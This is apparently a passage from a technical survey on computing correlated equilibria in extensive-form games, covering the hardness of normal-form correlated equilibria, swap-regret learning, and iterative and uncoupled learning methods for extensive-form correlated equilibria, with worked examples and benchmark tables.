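The ellipsoid method finds an EFCE or an LCE of any game tree with perfect recall, but it does not settle the case of the NFCE, where each player reads a complete plan before play starts. The mediator of an NFCE can leave after handing out the plans, whereas an EFCE needs someone to keep the recommendations sealed until the game ends. In 2008, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, Huang and von Stengel, and von Stengel and Forges all left open how hard it is to find some NFCE of a game tree, with no requirement on which one. Finding the best NFCE is EXPTIME-complete.

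For two players, finding an NFCE was known from the start to be in PPAD, because every Nash equilibrium is also an NFCE and Lemke's algorithm on the sequence form finds a Nash equilibrium. This argument fails with three or more players, because the only exact Nash equilibrium may have irrational probabilities.

### A trillion possible swaps

In the game where two players each see one of 20 cards and then bet or fold, the linear program for the NFCE has 1.1 trillion unknowns. The dual used by the ellipsoid method has about as many switching rates for each player, and the method's oracle would need the stationary distribution of a Markov chain on a million plans. Sequences can't replace the plans as they do for the EFCE, because a player who has read the whole plan can make any move depend on any part of it. For example, the player can bet with the seventh card exactly when the plan is to fold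 with the third.

The size of the solution is not the obstacle. A bound in Noah Stein's 2007 master's thesis implies that every tree has an NFCE that uses at most

$$K = 1 + \sum_i d_i(d_i+1)$$

combinations of plans, where $d_i$ adds up, over player *i*'s information sets, the number of moves minus one. In the card game both $d_i$ are 20, so 841 of the 1.1 trillion combinations are enough. Checking such a list is easy too, since one pass over the tree finds a player's best alternative to each plan on it. The hard part is finding the list.

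Proving that the problem is hard was also difficult because, as Anagnostides and colleagues explain, the correlated equilibria of a game form a convex set, and the known techniques for proving PPAD-hardness don't work for problems with convex solution sets.

### Swap regret

Farina and Pipis distinguish three grades of algorithm. The strongest finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time. The next finds an equilibrium with error ε in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. The weakest runs in time polynomial in the size of the game for each fixed ε, but its running time may grow exponentially in 1/ε. In 2023, two groups independently found an algorithm of the weakest kind for the NFCE.

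Their algorithms let the players play the game repeatedly and learn. Let $r_t(i)$ be the payoff of plan *i* in round *t*, and $p_t(i)$ the probability with which the player uses it. The average swap regret after *T* rounds is

$$\max_\phi\ \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \sum_i p_t(i)\,\big[r_t(\phi(i)) - r_t(i)\big],$$

where φ assigns a replacement to every plan. Ordinary regret allows only one replacement for all plans. Suppose every player's average swap regret is at most ε. A mediator can then pick one of the rounds at random and draw each player's plan from that round's probabilities. Any deviation from the mediator's recommendations is a function φ, so no player gains more than ε, and the result is an ε-approximate NFCE.

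Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour's 2007 method needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of plans *N*. Peng and Rubinstein (2023) reduced this to $(\log N/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*. Yuval Dagan, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich found a very similar algorithm at the same time.

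The algorithm runs *M* copies of multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule that gives each plan a probability proportional to $e^{\eta \cdot \text{(its total payoff so far)}}$. Copy *k* updates every $H^{k-1}$ rounds and restarts every $H^k$ rounds, so copy 1 updates every round and restarts every *H* rounds. In each round the player follows a randomly chosen copy.

Let $B_k$ be the total payoff from choosing, in hindsight, the best single plan for each block of $H^k$ rounds.

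- Copy *k* keeps its probabilities fixed for $H^{k-1}$ rounds at a time, so no swap function can raise its payoff above $B_{k-1}$.
- Multiplicative weights do almost as well as the best single plan between restarts, so copy *k* earns almost $B_k$.

Swapping therefore gains at most about $B_{k-1} - B_k$ on copy *k*. Over all copies, these bounds sum to $B_0 - B_M$ because the other terms cancel, and this is at most *T* if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The player follows each copy a fraction 1/*M* of the time, so the average swap regret is at most 1/*M* plus the learning error. With *M* = 2/ε and *H* = 16 ln *N*/ε², both terms are at most ε/2.

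In a tree, the player does not need to store the weights of all plans. In the card game, a plan's total payoff is a sum with one term for each card, so its exponential is a product, and the player can decide separately for each card whether to bet. In other trees, the player can avoid storing the weights by making a pass from the leaves to the root with the sum of exponentials that the smoothing methods use. Since ln *N* is at most polynomial in the size of the tree, the algorithm runs in polynomial time for fixed ε.

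The algorithm would still take far too long to run. For the card game with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ rounds for ε = 1/2, 3 × 10²⁸ for ε = 1/4 and 3 × 10⁶⁶ for ε = 1/8. The improvement is that the number of rounds grows more slowly with the size of the game. With ε = 1/2, doubling the number of cards multiplies the number of rounds by 16, whereas it multiplies Blum and Mansour's bound by about two million.

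### Why faster learning is impossible

Both groups also proved that no learner can do much better when the game is a payoff table. Their proofs let an adversary choose every plan's payoff separately, which a game tree doesn't allow. For example, two plans that differ at only one information set earn the same payoff whenever play doesn't reach that set.

Anagnostides and colleagues found a way around this. In their decision problem, the learner picks one of *k* rows, the environment picks one of *n* columns, and the learner then picks one of two actions. A plan consists of a row and a string of *n* binary choices. The adversary draws many such strings at random and rewards agreement with one of them at a time. If *n* = 1,000, two random strings agree in about 500 places, give or take 16, so the payoff (agreements minus disagreements, divided by *n*) is 1 for the rewarded string and close to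 0 for the others. Exponentially many plans then behave like unrelated rows of a table, and the learner can't favour a string before the adversary first uses it.

It follows that there are trees with *d* leaves on which every learner needs at least

$$\exp\!\big(c \cdot \min\{d^{1/14},\, \varepsilon^{-1/6}\}\big)$$

rounds to bring its swap regret down to ε, for some constant *c*. The bound doesn't depend on unproved assumptions, and it holds for learners with unlimited computing power. It applies only to learning against arbitrary payoffs, so an algorithm that reads the whole game tree could still be fast.

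### Fixed sets

Anagnostides and colleagues' hardness proof for games on polytopes, by contrast, applies to every kind of algorithm. It uses the imitation game from the proof about contractions, but *f* need not be a contraction, and each player's loss is the squared distance to their target. Player 1 chooses *x* and wants to match player 2's point *y*, while player 2 wants to match *f*(*x*). A player's best reply to a recommendation is their average target given that recommendation. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended *x* is therefore an average of recommended *y*'s, and each *y* is an average of images *f*(*x*). The recommended *x*'s form what Anagnostides and colleagues call a fixed set, in which every point is an average of images of points in the set.

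A fixed point is a fixed set with one element, and finding one is PPAD-hard in general. Larger fixed sets can be easier to find. If *f* turns a disc by 90 degrees, the corners of any square around the centre form a fixed set, although the centre is the only fixed point. To rule out such solutions, the proof slows the function down to

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha f(x),$$

which has the same fixed points but moves every point only a fraction α of the way. A cycle of *k* points now spans a distance of at most *k*α. If the list of recommendations has limited length and α is small enough, all points of the cycle lie close together, near a fixed point of *f*. For sets that aren't cycles, the proof uses several values of α at once, an idea that came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. The number of values needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

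The limit on the list's length is essential, because without it the points visited by applying *f* about 1/ε times already form an approximate fixed set.

The payoffs in a polytope game must be linear in each player's own strategy, so the proof moves the squares from the payoffs into the strategy sets. It adds a few coordinates for each coordinate *x*, with linear constraints that keep one of them at or above a piecewise-linear approximation of *x*². Each added coordinate doubles the number of pieces and cuts the error to a quarter. The resulting games are PPAD-hard for any fixed polynomial limit on the list when the permitted error is exponentially small. They are also hard at polynomially small errors, assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which states that approximately satisfying even most of the gates in a certain kind of circuit is PPAD-hard. OpenAI had recently announced a proof of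 the conjecture, but Anagnostides and colleagues keep it as an assumption until human experts have verified the proof.

The rules for realization plans in a tree only split one weight among several moves and don't supply the constraints that the approximation of *x*² needs. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore list game trees as an open case.

### When players see everything

The dependence on 1/ε is polynomial for one large class of sequential games, finite-horizon Markov games, which last a fixed number of rounds. In each round, all players see the current state and move simultaneously, and their moves determine the probabilities of the next state.

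The obvious method of solving the last round first and working backwards can fail to produce an NFCE. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*. Player 1 can stop, for a payoff of 5/4, or enter a second round, where both players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. They get (2, 1) if both choose Bach, (1, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and 0 each otherwise. If a fair coin picks the concert for both, player 1 gets 3/2 on average, more than the 5/4 from stopping. But a player 1 who has read "enter, then Stravinsky" expects only 1 and stops. The scheme would work with sealed envelopes, because player 1 would learn the result of the coin toss only after entering.

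The remedy is to use, in every round, a correlated equilibrium in which a player expects the same payoff whichever recommendation they hear. A player who reads the plan in advance then has no reason to avoid a later state. In the example, always recommending Bach meets this condition, and player 1 enters. The algorithm finds such equilibria by trying every combination of payoffs on a fine grid and solving a linear program for each. For a fixed number of players, it runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε.

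The method requires the mediator to draw the recommendations for different states independently. Under that condition, the problem is PPAD-hard even with two rounds, either for three players if the error must be exponentially small, or for n players if the allowed error is on the order of 1/n. The method doesn't extend to trees with hidden moves, where an information set can link parts of the tree that could otherwise be solved separately.

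### An exact equilibrium from an approximate one

In November 2026, Cheval and colleagues proved, with the help of GPT-6.2 Astra, that finding an exact NFCE is in PPAD for any number of players. Their algorithm turns an approximate Nash equilibrium into an exact NFCE in polynomial time.

An example of how the steps fit together is the three-player game whose only Nash equilibrium has players 1 and 2 each going in with probability 1/√2. Players 1 and 2 each get 0 for staying out. For going in, each gets 1, plus 1 if the other also goes in, minus 4 if player 3 bets. Player 3 gets 1 for not betting. A bet gives player 3 a payoff of 2 if both others go in and 0 otherwise.

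1. Find an approximate Nash equilibrium. By Etessami's theorem this is in PPAD, even if the permitted error has polynomially many digits. Suppose players 1 and 2 go in with probability 0.7 and player 3 bets with probability 0.425. Players 1 and 2 are then indifferent. Player 3 gets 0.98 from betting and 1 from not betting, and could gain 0.0085 on average by never betting.
2. Turn each strategy into a lottery over at most $d_i + 1$ plans, using Koller and Megiddo's method. If the mediator draws the plans independently, a player's own plan reveals nothing about the others', so the result is an approximate NFCE. Here it has eight outcomes, but with thirty players who have two plans each it would have more than a billion.
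3. Shorten the list without changing any player's incentives. For each plan a player may hear, $d_i$ numbers determine the gains from all alternative plans. That makes at most *K* − 1 numbers in total, and a lottery over at most *K* outcomes can reproduce them all. In the example *K* is 7. To avoid writing out the billion outcomes, the algorithm fixes the plans of one player at a time, leaves the remaining players random, and shortens the list after each player.
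4. Solve a linear program for new probabilities on the shortened list, now requiring that no player gain anything at all. As in the program for the EFCE, the dual of the best-response problem keeps the number of constraints polynomial.

| Outcome | Independent draws | Shortened list | Exact equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| both in, no bet | 0.28175 | 0.299 | 3/8 |
| both in, bet | 0.20825 | 0.191 | 1/8 |
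| only player 1 in, no bet | 0.12075 | 0 | 0 |
| only player 2 in, no bet | 0.12075 | 0 | 0 |
| only player 1 in, bet | 0.08925 | 0.072 | 0 |
| only player 2 in, bet | 0.08925 | 0.072 | 0 |
| both out, no bet | 0.05175 | 0.3105 | 3/8 |
| both out, bet | 0.03825 | 0.0555 | 1/8 |

Each player's gain from each deviation is the same in the first two columns of numbers, including player 3's gain of 0.0085. The last column is one solution of the linear program, in which players 1 and 2 follow a shared coin and player 3 independently bets a quarter of the time. A player who hears "in" expects 2 − 1 = 1, one who hears "out" would get 1 − 1 = 0 by going in, and player 3 gets 1 either way. The probabilities in this solution are all rational, although the game has no Nash equilibrium with only rational probabilities.

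The linear program in the last step might seem likely to have no solution. Cheval and colleagues rule this out by choosing the error in the first step small enough. For a given list, let *t* be the smallest value to which one can reduce the players' largest gain. This *t* is the optimum of a small linear program, so it is a ratio of two determinants whose size one can bound. Either *t* is zero or it is at least

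$$\big((K+1)B\big)^{-(K+1)},$$

where *B* is the product of the denominators of all chance probabilities and all payoffs, after rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. If the approximate equilibrium has a smaller error than this, *t* must be zero, and an exact equilibrium exists on the same list.

The proof requires an error of about 10⁻¹¹⁴ for the three-player game, although 0.0085 was small enough here. A PPAD algorithm can handle a number with 114 digits. But for a list of exponential length, the bound would have exponentially many digits, so the algorithm has to shorten the list first. The approximate Nash equilibrium doesn't have to be close to a true one, and finding one that is close could also require exponentially many digits when there are three or more players.

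### Hardness for short lists

The problem is in PPAD, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player table. Cheval and colleagues proved the converse, but only for the case where the list of plan combinations has a maximum length. For two players, that maximum is $(d_1+1)(d_2+1)$, the number of combinations that two independent lotteries may need.

Their proof starts from an *r* × *r* payoff table for which finding a Nash equilibrium with error 1/*r* is PPAD-hard. A public coin toss decides whether the players play the game in this table or a matching game, in which each picks one of *m* labels and player 1 wins if the labels agree. Otherwise player 2 wins. The players choose their labels bit by bit and stop at the first disagreement, which keeps the tree at about 6*m* nodes.

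In an NFCE, each player must consider all *m* labels of the opponent equally likely, whatever plan they have read. Otherwise player 1 could pick the opponent's likeliest label and win more than 1/*m* of the time, or player 2 could pick the least likely one and hold player 1 below 1/*m*. The list therefore needs at least *m*² entries for the labels alone. If it can't be much longer than that, the mediator has almost no room left to correlate the moves in the table. For a list of κ entries, the joint distribution of these moves differs from independent play by at most

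$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln(\kappa/m^2)}.$$

For *r* = 10, the proof uses *m* = 8,192, which gives a tree with 49,259 nodes. The limit is 8,201² = 67,256,401 entries, 0.2% more than *m*². The difference from independent play is then at most 0.033, so the move frequencies in the table form a Nash equilibrium with an error below 1/10.

Cheval and colleagues prove the same result if the limit is the larger of $(d_1+1)(d_2+1)$ and 1/36 of the square of the number of nodes. The second number alone could be too small to allow any equilibrium. For example, matching pennies has seven nodes, so it would be allowed only one entry, but it has no equilibrium without randomizing.

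The limit on the list's length makes the problem hard, since the same trees are easy if the list may be longer. A linear program finds a correlated equilibrium of the *r* × *r* table on at most 1 + 2*r*(*r* − 1) cells, and the mediator can combine each cell with all *m*² pairs of labels. For *r* = 10, the list has up to 181*m*² entries, which is over the limit but still polynomial.

A proof of hardness without the limit would therefore need different trees. Cheval and colleagues leave open whether such a proof exists and whether the problem stays hard under more generous limits. No polynomial-time algorithm is known. Even for two-player trees, no known algorithm finds an approximate NFCE in time polynomial in 1/ε.

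## Iterative methods for correlated equilibrium, 2019–2026

By 2008, two polynomial-time methods could compute an EFCE. A linear program finds the best one in two-player trees without chance moves, and the ellipsoid method finds some EFCE in any tree with perfect recall. Neither works on large games, because the ellipsoid method takes too many steps and the linear program runs out of memory, as linear programming did on large poker games, but at much smaller game sizes.

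The zero-sum program has roughly one unknown per sequence, while the EFCE program has one per relevant pair of sequences. In the application game with *n* signals, the student has 2*n* + 3 sequences, the professor has 2*n* + 1, and all pairs are relevant. With 1,000 signals, the tree has 6,003 nodes and the players have 4,004 sequences in total, but the correlation plan has 2,003 × 2,001 entries, about 4 million. Doubling the number of signals roughly doubles the tree and quadruples the plan, to about 16 million entries.

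### A mediator against a deviator

Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, turned the search for an EFCE into a zero-sum game. A mediator chooses the correlation plan *z*, and a deviator tries to profit from it. The deviator picks a player, a trigger σ at some information set *h*, and a continuation from there. If $y_\rho$ is the continuation's weight on the sequence ρ, a deviation by player 1 gains

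$$g_\sigma(z,y) = \sum_{\rho,\tau} y_\rho\,A_{\rho\tau}\,z(\sigma,\tau) - u_\sigma,$$

where ρ runs over player 1's sequences that end at *h* or later, and $u_\sigma$ is the payoff from obeying. For a fixed trigger, the gain is linear in *z* and linear in *y*. The deviator can also randomize over triggers, which works like an extra first move in the deviator's own tree. The mediator minimizes the largest gain. The value of the game is always 0, because an EFCE exists and the deviator can always choose a continuation that simply obeys.

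In the application game, suppose the mediator always recommends G and X and tells the professor to accept only X. The trigger G with the continuation BX then gains

$$6z(G,a_X) - 4z(GX,a_X) - 4z(GY,a_Y) = 6 - 4 - 0 = 2.$$

Under the coin scheme the same deviation gains 3 − 4 = −1, and the deviator can do no better than 0.

Replacing the deviator's maximization with its dual gives back the linear program of von Stengel and Forges. The zero-sum form lets the mediator improve *z* in small steps without factorizing a matrix. In each step, a pass over the tree finds the most profitable deviation, and the mediator moves *z* in the direction that reduces that deviation's gain. The step uses a subgradient rather than a gradient because the largest gain is not differentiable where the best deviation changes.

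With a step size of 0.05 in the example, $z(G,a_X)$ falls from 1 to 0.7, $z(GX,a_X)$ rises from 1 to 1.2, and $z(GY,a_Y)$ rises from 0 to 0.2. The new table is no longer a correlation plan, because the entries for GX and GY in the column for $a_X$ no longer add up to the entry for G. The nearest column with consistent sums has 0.905 for G, 1.052 for GX and −0.148 for GY. Probabilities can't be negative, but setting the GY entry to zero makes the sums inconsistent again.

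Moving to the nearest table that satisfies all the constraints would avoid this, but nobody knew a fast way to do it. Farina and colleagues therefore correct the table for one kind of constraint at a time, cycling through player 1's consistency constraints, player 2's, and the sign constraints. Each step takes little computation because player 1's constraints can be handled column by column and player 2's row by row, and each row or column needs only a small linear system whose factors contain no extra nonzero entries. The method eventually converges, but no bound on its speed is known.

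One can also use the same game to find equilibria with high total payoff. The deviator gets one more option, whose payoff is a target τ minus the players' total payoff under *z*. If the mediator can still keep the deviator's payoff at or below 0, some EFCE has a total payoff of at least τ, and one can try again with a higher τ.

### Battleship and Sheriff

Farina and colleagues proposed two test games for the EFCE because there were no standard ones. In one, Battleship, the players place their ships secretly and shoot in turns. A player gets the value of the ships they sink, minus γ times the value of the ships they lose. If γ is greater than 1, every sinking lowers the total payoff, so the players share an interest in missing.

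One version has a grid of three cells, one ship of value 1 per player, two shots each, and γ = 2. In the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, both players place and shoot at random, and both ships survive with probability 1/9. A mediator can raise this probability to 5/18, and the total payoff from −8/9 to −13/18, by recommending mostly deliberate misses.

The first recommended shot hits with probability only 2/27. If player 1 shot at either of the other two cells instead, the shot would hit with probability 25/54. But player 2 sees where the shot lands, and if it is not the recommended cell, player 2's next envelope contains the location of player 1's ship. Deviating therefore gives player 1 a payoff of 1 with probability 25/54 and −2 otherwise, about −0.61 on average, compared with −0.11 for obeying.

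In Sheriff, a smuggler loads up to $n_{\max}$ illegal items and then offers the sheriff a bribe in each of *r* rounds, which the sheriff accepts or refuses. Only the last round counts. If the sheriff accepts a bribe *b*, the smuggler gets 5 per item minus *b*, and the sheriff gets *b*. If the sheriff refuses and inspects the cargo, the smuggler pays 1 per item, or receives 1 if there are none. With bribes of 0, 1 or 2, the EFCE with the highest total payoff gives the smuggler and the sheriff these payoffs:

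| Rounds of bribes | At most 1 item | At most 2 items | At most 5 items | At most 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 2.28 and 1.26 | 1.76 and 0.93 |
| Two | 3 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 7.26 and 1.82 |
| Three | 3 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |

A larger cargo hold can hurt both players, and extra rounds of meaningless bribes can undo the harm. The bribes before the last round serve as a password, like the signal in the application game. The mediator recommends loading two items and only then reveals which of these bribes to offer, so a smuggler who loads ten items has to guess. With two rounds there are three possible passwords, so the guess succeeds a third of the time and the smuggler's expected payoff is 48/3 − 10 × 2/3 ≈ 9.3, more than the 8 from obeying. With three rounds there are nine passwords, and the expected payoff from loading ten items falls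 to about −3.6. If the hold fits only five items, three passwords are enough, because the expected payoff from cheating is about 4.3.

### Where the commercial solver runs out of memory

Farina and colleagues compared the subgradient method with the commercial solver Gurobi on a machine with 64 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The next table gives the time each took until no constraint was violated by more than the stated error. For Gurobi, it gives the fastest time across three algorithms and three formulations of the program. The row with 26.4 million pairs comes from the version of *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* submitted for review.

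| Battleship game | Sequences of players 1 and 2 | Relevant pairs | Gurobi, error 0.1 | Gurobi, error 0.001 | Subgradient, error 0.1 | Subgradient, error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 grid, 3 shots, ship length 1 | 741 and 917 | 35,241 | 2 s | 2 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| 3 × 2 grid, 3 shots, ship length 1 | 15,000 and 47,000 | 3.89 million | 3 min 6 s | 3 min 24 s | 8 s | 52 s |
| 3 × 2 grid, 4 shots, ship length 1 | 145,000 and 306,000 | 26.4 million | 42 min 39 s | 43 min | 2 min 48 s | 23 min 24 s |
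| 3 × 2 grid, 4 shots, ship length 2 | 970,000 and 2.27 million | 111 million | out of memory | out of memory | over 6 h | over 6 h |

Battleship suits the correlation plan because most pairs of sequences never occur in the same play. Only 3.89 million of the second game's roughly 700 million pairs are relevant, about 63 per sequence. Gurobi still needed more than 500 gigabytes for the largest game, over 4,500 bytes per relevant pair.

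Gurobi spends most of its time on preprocessing and ordering the variables, so extra accuracy takes little more time. In the game with 26.4 million pairs, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 took Gurobi another 21 seconds, while the subgradient method took eight times as long to reach 0.001 as to reach 0.1. On Sheriff games with 6.5 to 10 million relevant pairs, the subgradient method was 17 to 20 times faster than Gurobi at reaching an error of 2. In the largest of these games, Gurobi reached an error of 0.5 in 1,829 seconds, and the subgradient method had not reached it after an hour. Payoffs in these games go up to 50, so an error of 2 can be useful for a first look, but the subgradient method isn't a general replacement for Gurobi.

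The subgradient method failed on the largest Battleship game because each step took about an hour, most of it spent fixing violations of the consistency constraints. The method also needs a step size tuned to the game, and its intermediate tables are not valid correlation plans.

### Building correlation plans by splitting

Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019) removed these problems in *Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, by constructing the table so that it never violates a constraint. Their tool is the scaled extension. Given a set *X*, a set *Y* and a linear function *h* that is nonnegative on *X*, possibly with a constant term, it forms the set of all pairs

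$$\big(x,\ h(x)\,y\big) \quad \text{with } x \in X,\ y \in Y.$$

If *y* is a probability distribution, this operation splits a number $h(x)$ already in the table into new entries. Realization plans are built this way, since each information set splits the weight of the sequence leading to it. Correlation plans are harder to build because every entry belongs to both a row and a column, and the entries must sum correctly along each.

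A suitable order makes some of the constraints hold automatically. In the application game, the 35 entries can be filled in as follows:

1. Start with 1 for the pair of empty sequences. Split it between G and B, and split each type's weight between its two signals. This fills the first column.
2. In each of the rows GX, GY, BX and BY, split the first entry between accepting and refusing X. Split it again, independently, between accepting and refusing Y. This adds 16 entries.
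3. Get the 12 remaining entries, in the rows for G, B and the empty sequence, by adding up the rows below them.

The professor's constraints in those last three rows then hold because they are sums of constraints that already hold. The opposite order can fail. Suppose we first give each of the professor's four replies probability 1/2, then assign both replies to X entirely to the row GX and both replies to Y entirely to the row GY. The replies to X then imply that the student always sends X as a G, while the replies to Y imply that the student never does.

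In two-player trees without chance moves, a workable order always exists because two linked pairs of information sets always overlap. A mediator can fill the envelopes one at a time for a similar reason. Farina and Sandholm later extended the construction to triangle-free trees and used it in their iterative method for five-rank Goofspiel.

The application game's table needs only 11 splits, and each is a small decision that a regret-minimizing rule can make separately. After every round, the method goes through the splits in reverse order and adds the average payoff of each split to the payoff of the entry that was divided. For realization plans, this procedure is CFR. The deviator also minimizes regret, using one copy of the continuation problem for each trigger and another rule to choose among the triggers. As in zero-sum games, the gap of the average strategies is at most the sum of the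 two players' average regrets. Each round takes time proportional to the number of relevant pairs, and there is no step size to tune.

Farina and colleagues ran this method on the three larger Battleship games, using an ordinary computer with 8 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. On that computer, Gurobi could solve only the smallest of the three, which has 3.89 million pairs. Its barrier method converged faster than the new method on that game once preprocessing had finished. The new method used at most 2 gigabytes even for 111 million pairs, or fewer than 20 bytes per pair, and took 40 seconds to work out the order of the splits.

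### Players who learn separately

These methods still store a number for every relevant pair, and they work only if the consistency constraints describe exactly what a mediator can do. Another approach drops the correlation plan and lets each player learn separately. The players repeat the game and adjust their strategies based on their own payoffs, without knowing the payoffs of the others. Game theorists call such learning rules uncoupled.

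In a zero-sum game, the average strategies of players with low regret approach a Nash equilibrium, but in general-sum games they may not. Suppose the drivers in the crossroads game alternate between "row goes, column stops" and "row stops, column goes". Each driver's average payoff is 1/2. Always going would give −2 on average and always stopping would give 0, so neither driver has any regret. Each driver's average strategy is to go half the time. If both follow it independently, they crash a quarter of the time and each gets −1 on average. Either driver would do better by always stopping, so the average strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

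As with swap regret, the record of joint play is still useful. In this example, recommending the moves of a randomly chosen past round reproduces the traffic light. If all players have low ordinary regret, the record approaches the set of normal-form coarse correlated equilibria (NFCCEs), even in game trees. This guarantee is weak because an NFCCE need not deter a player from following the mediator until a particular recommendation arrives and then deviating. *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) illustrates the difference with a Battleship game on a 2 × 1 grid, where NFCCEs achieve some payoffs that no EFCE can.

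Celli, Farina and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, found the first uncoupled rules that lead to an EFCE. They replaced ordinary regret with trigger regret. Let $\pi_t$ be the player's plan in round *t*, and let σ be a sequence whose last move is at information set *h*. Then

$$R_\sigma = \max_{\hat\pi} \sum_{t:\ \pi_t \text{ contains } \sigma} \big[V^t_h(\hat\pi) - V^t_h(\pi_t)\big],$$

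where $V^t_h(\pi)$ is the payoff from *h* onwards with plan π against the other players' plans in round *t*. The sum counts only the rounds in which the player's plan leads to *h* and makes the move that σ ends with. It measures how much the player would have gained by switching, in all those rounds, to the best single continuation. If the largest trigger regret of any player is at most ε*T* after *T* rounds, the record of joint play is an ε-approximate EFCE, because the conditions are those for a trigger deviation written out for the recorded plans.

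### One round of learning

Internal counterfactual regret minimization (ICFR) chooses a move at each information set, from the root downwards. If the moves chosen so far lead to the information set, ICFR chooses the next move using a rule for internal regret, which is the gain from replacing one particular move with another whenever it was chosen. If an earlier move rules the information set out, ICFR instead uses an ordinary regret rule specific to that earlier move.

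In the application game, the student has an internal rule at each of the three information sets. The student also has two ordinary rules, one for the signal of type B when the student picks G and one for the signal of type G when the student picks B. The student needs a signal for the type that the plan doesn't pick, because the value of switching types depends on what the student would then send.

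Suppose that in round 1 the student's rules choose G, then X for type G and X for type B, while the professor accepts X and refuses Y. The student gets 4 and the professor 10. The updates are:

- At the root, G earned 4, and B followed by X would have earned 6. The regret for replacing G with B rises by 2.
- After G, replacing X with Y would have lost 4, so that regret falls by 4.
- For type B, the ordinary rule compares X, worth 6, with Y, worth 0, and keeps X as the better choice.
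- The two rules that were not in use receive no update.
- After X, the professor would have lost 4 by refusing. After Y, nothing changes, because the student didn't send Y.

A common internal rule treats the positive regrets as switching rates and plays the stationary distribution, as the separation oracle for the EFCE does. Here it moves the student from G to B in round 2. If the student then sends X and the professor still accepts, the student gets 6 and the professor 0. The professor's regret for not refusing X rises by 6, to 2, so the professor starts to refuse X. Under these rules, the professor therefore learns to punish a student who always sends the same signal as a B.

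Celli and colleagues prove that the record of play converges to an EFCE with probability 1, for any number of players and with chance moves. Each player stores regrets for pairs of their own moves rather than for pairs of sequences from two players. This saves much memory in deep trees with few moves at each step, but little in the application game with 1,000 signals, because the internal rule for each type stores a number for every pair of signals.

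Celli and colleagues tested the algorithm on poker variants, Goofspiel and Battleship for up to 10,000 rounds and found that the error after *T* rounds was roughly proportional to 1/*T*. Battleship was the hardest, apparently because its equilibria need many different combinations of plans. On a three-player game of Leduc poker (a small version of hold'em) with 9,882 information sets, the algorithm found an NFCCE with an error of 0.1 in about nine hours. Earlier algorithms had failed to do this within 24 hours on a version with only 1,200 information sets.

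### Faster rates

Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, gave a version with a bound on its speed. They write each trigger deviation as a matrix that acts on the player's sequence weights. The deviation that replaces G by B and X, for example, moves the weight of G to B and BX, deletes the weights of GX and GY, and leaves everything else alone. In round *t*, an ordinary regret minimizer chooses a mixture $M_t$ of such matrices, and the player plays a strategy that it leaves unchanged, $x_t = M_t x_t$. With $\ell_t$ for the vector of payoffs per sequence, the regret of this choice is

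$$\max_M \sum_t \big[\ell_t^\top M x_t - \ell_t^\top M_t x_t\big] = \max_M \sum_t \big[\ell_t^\top M x_t - \ell_t^\top x_t\big],$$

and the right side is the player's trigger regret. One pass from the root downwards finds $x_t$. The error after *T* rounds is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ with high probability.

*Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) improved the error after $T$ rounds from order $T^{-1/2}$ to $T^{-3/4}$. It used predictive rules, under which players choose strategies by assuming that the next payoffs will resemble the last ones. This assumption is accurate if all the players use such rules, because their strategies then change slowly. Later that year Ioannis Anagnostides, Farina and Sandholm reached an error of order $\ln T/T$. If all constants were 1, reaching an error of one millionth would take a trillion rounds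 at the $T^{-1/2}$ rate, 100 million at $T^{-3/4}$ and about 17 million at $\ln T/T$. The real constants grow with the size of the game.

In 2024 Brian Zhang, Farina and Sandholm extended the approach to the linear-deviation correlated equilibrium (LCE). They showed that a linear deviation is equivalent to asking a mediator for one's recommendations in an order that need not match the order of play. The resulting algorithms were several orders of magnitude faster in practice than earlier ones for LCEs.

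### Learning the best equilibrium

Players who learn separately cannot control which equilibrium they reach. In the application game, if the professor refuses everyone and the student always picks B, no trigger regret is positive, and play can stay there with payoffs (0, 6). Celli and colleagues ran their algorithm 100 times on a two-player Goofspiel game and found total payoffs not far below the best possible, but nothing guarantees this.

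*Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2023) brings the objective back. It presents the best equilibrium as the mediator's optimal strategy in a zero-sum game. With the notation of the program for communication equilibria, the game is

$$\max_\mu\ \min_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\ c^\top\mu - \lambda \sum_i \big(x_i^\top A_i\mu - a_i^\top\mu\big).$$

The mediator maximizes the objective $c^\top\mu$ minus a penalty of λ for each unit that a player could gain by deviating. The opponent chooses the deviations. The penalty is never negative because the opponent can choose honesty and obedience.

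The penalty λ must be large enough to keep the mediator from breaking the constraints. In the crossroads game, let the objective be the probability that both drivers stop, which is at most 5/7 in a correlated equilibrium. If the mediator always recommends stopping, each driver could gain 1 by going, so the mediator gets 1 − 2λ. With λ = 0.1 this is 0.8, which is more than 5/7, so the mediator does better by breaking the constraints. Once λ exceeds 1/7, the equilibrium is the best choice. This threshold equals the multiplier on each of the two binding constraints in the proof of the 5/7 bound.

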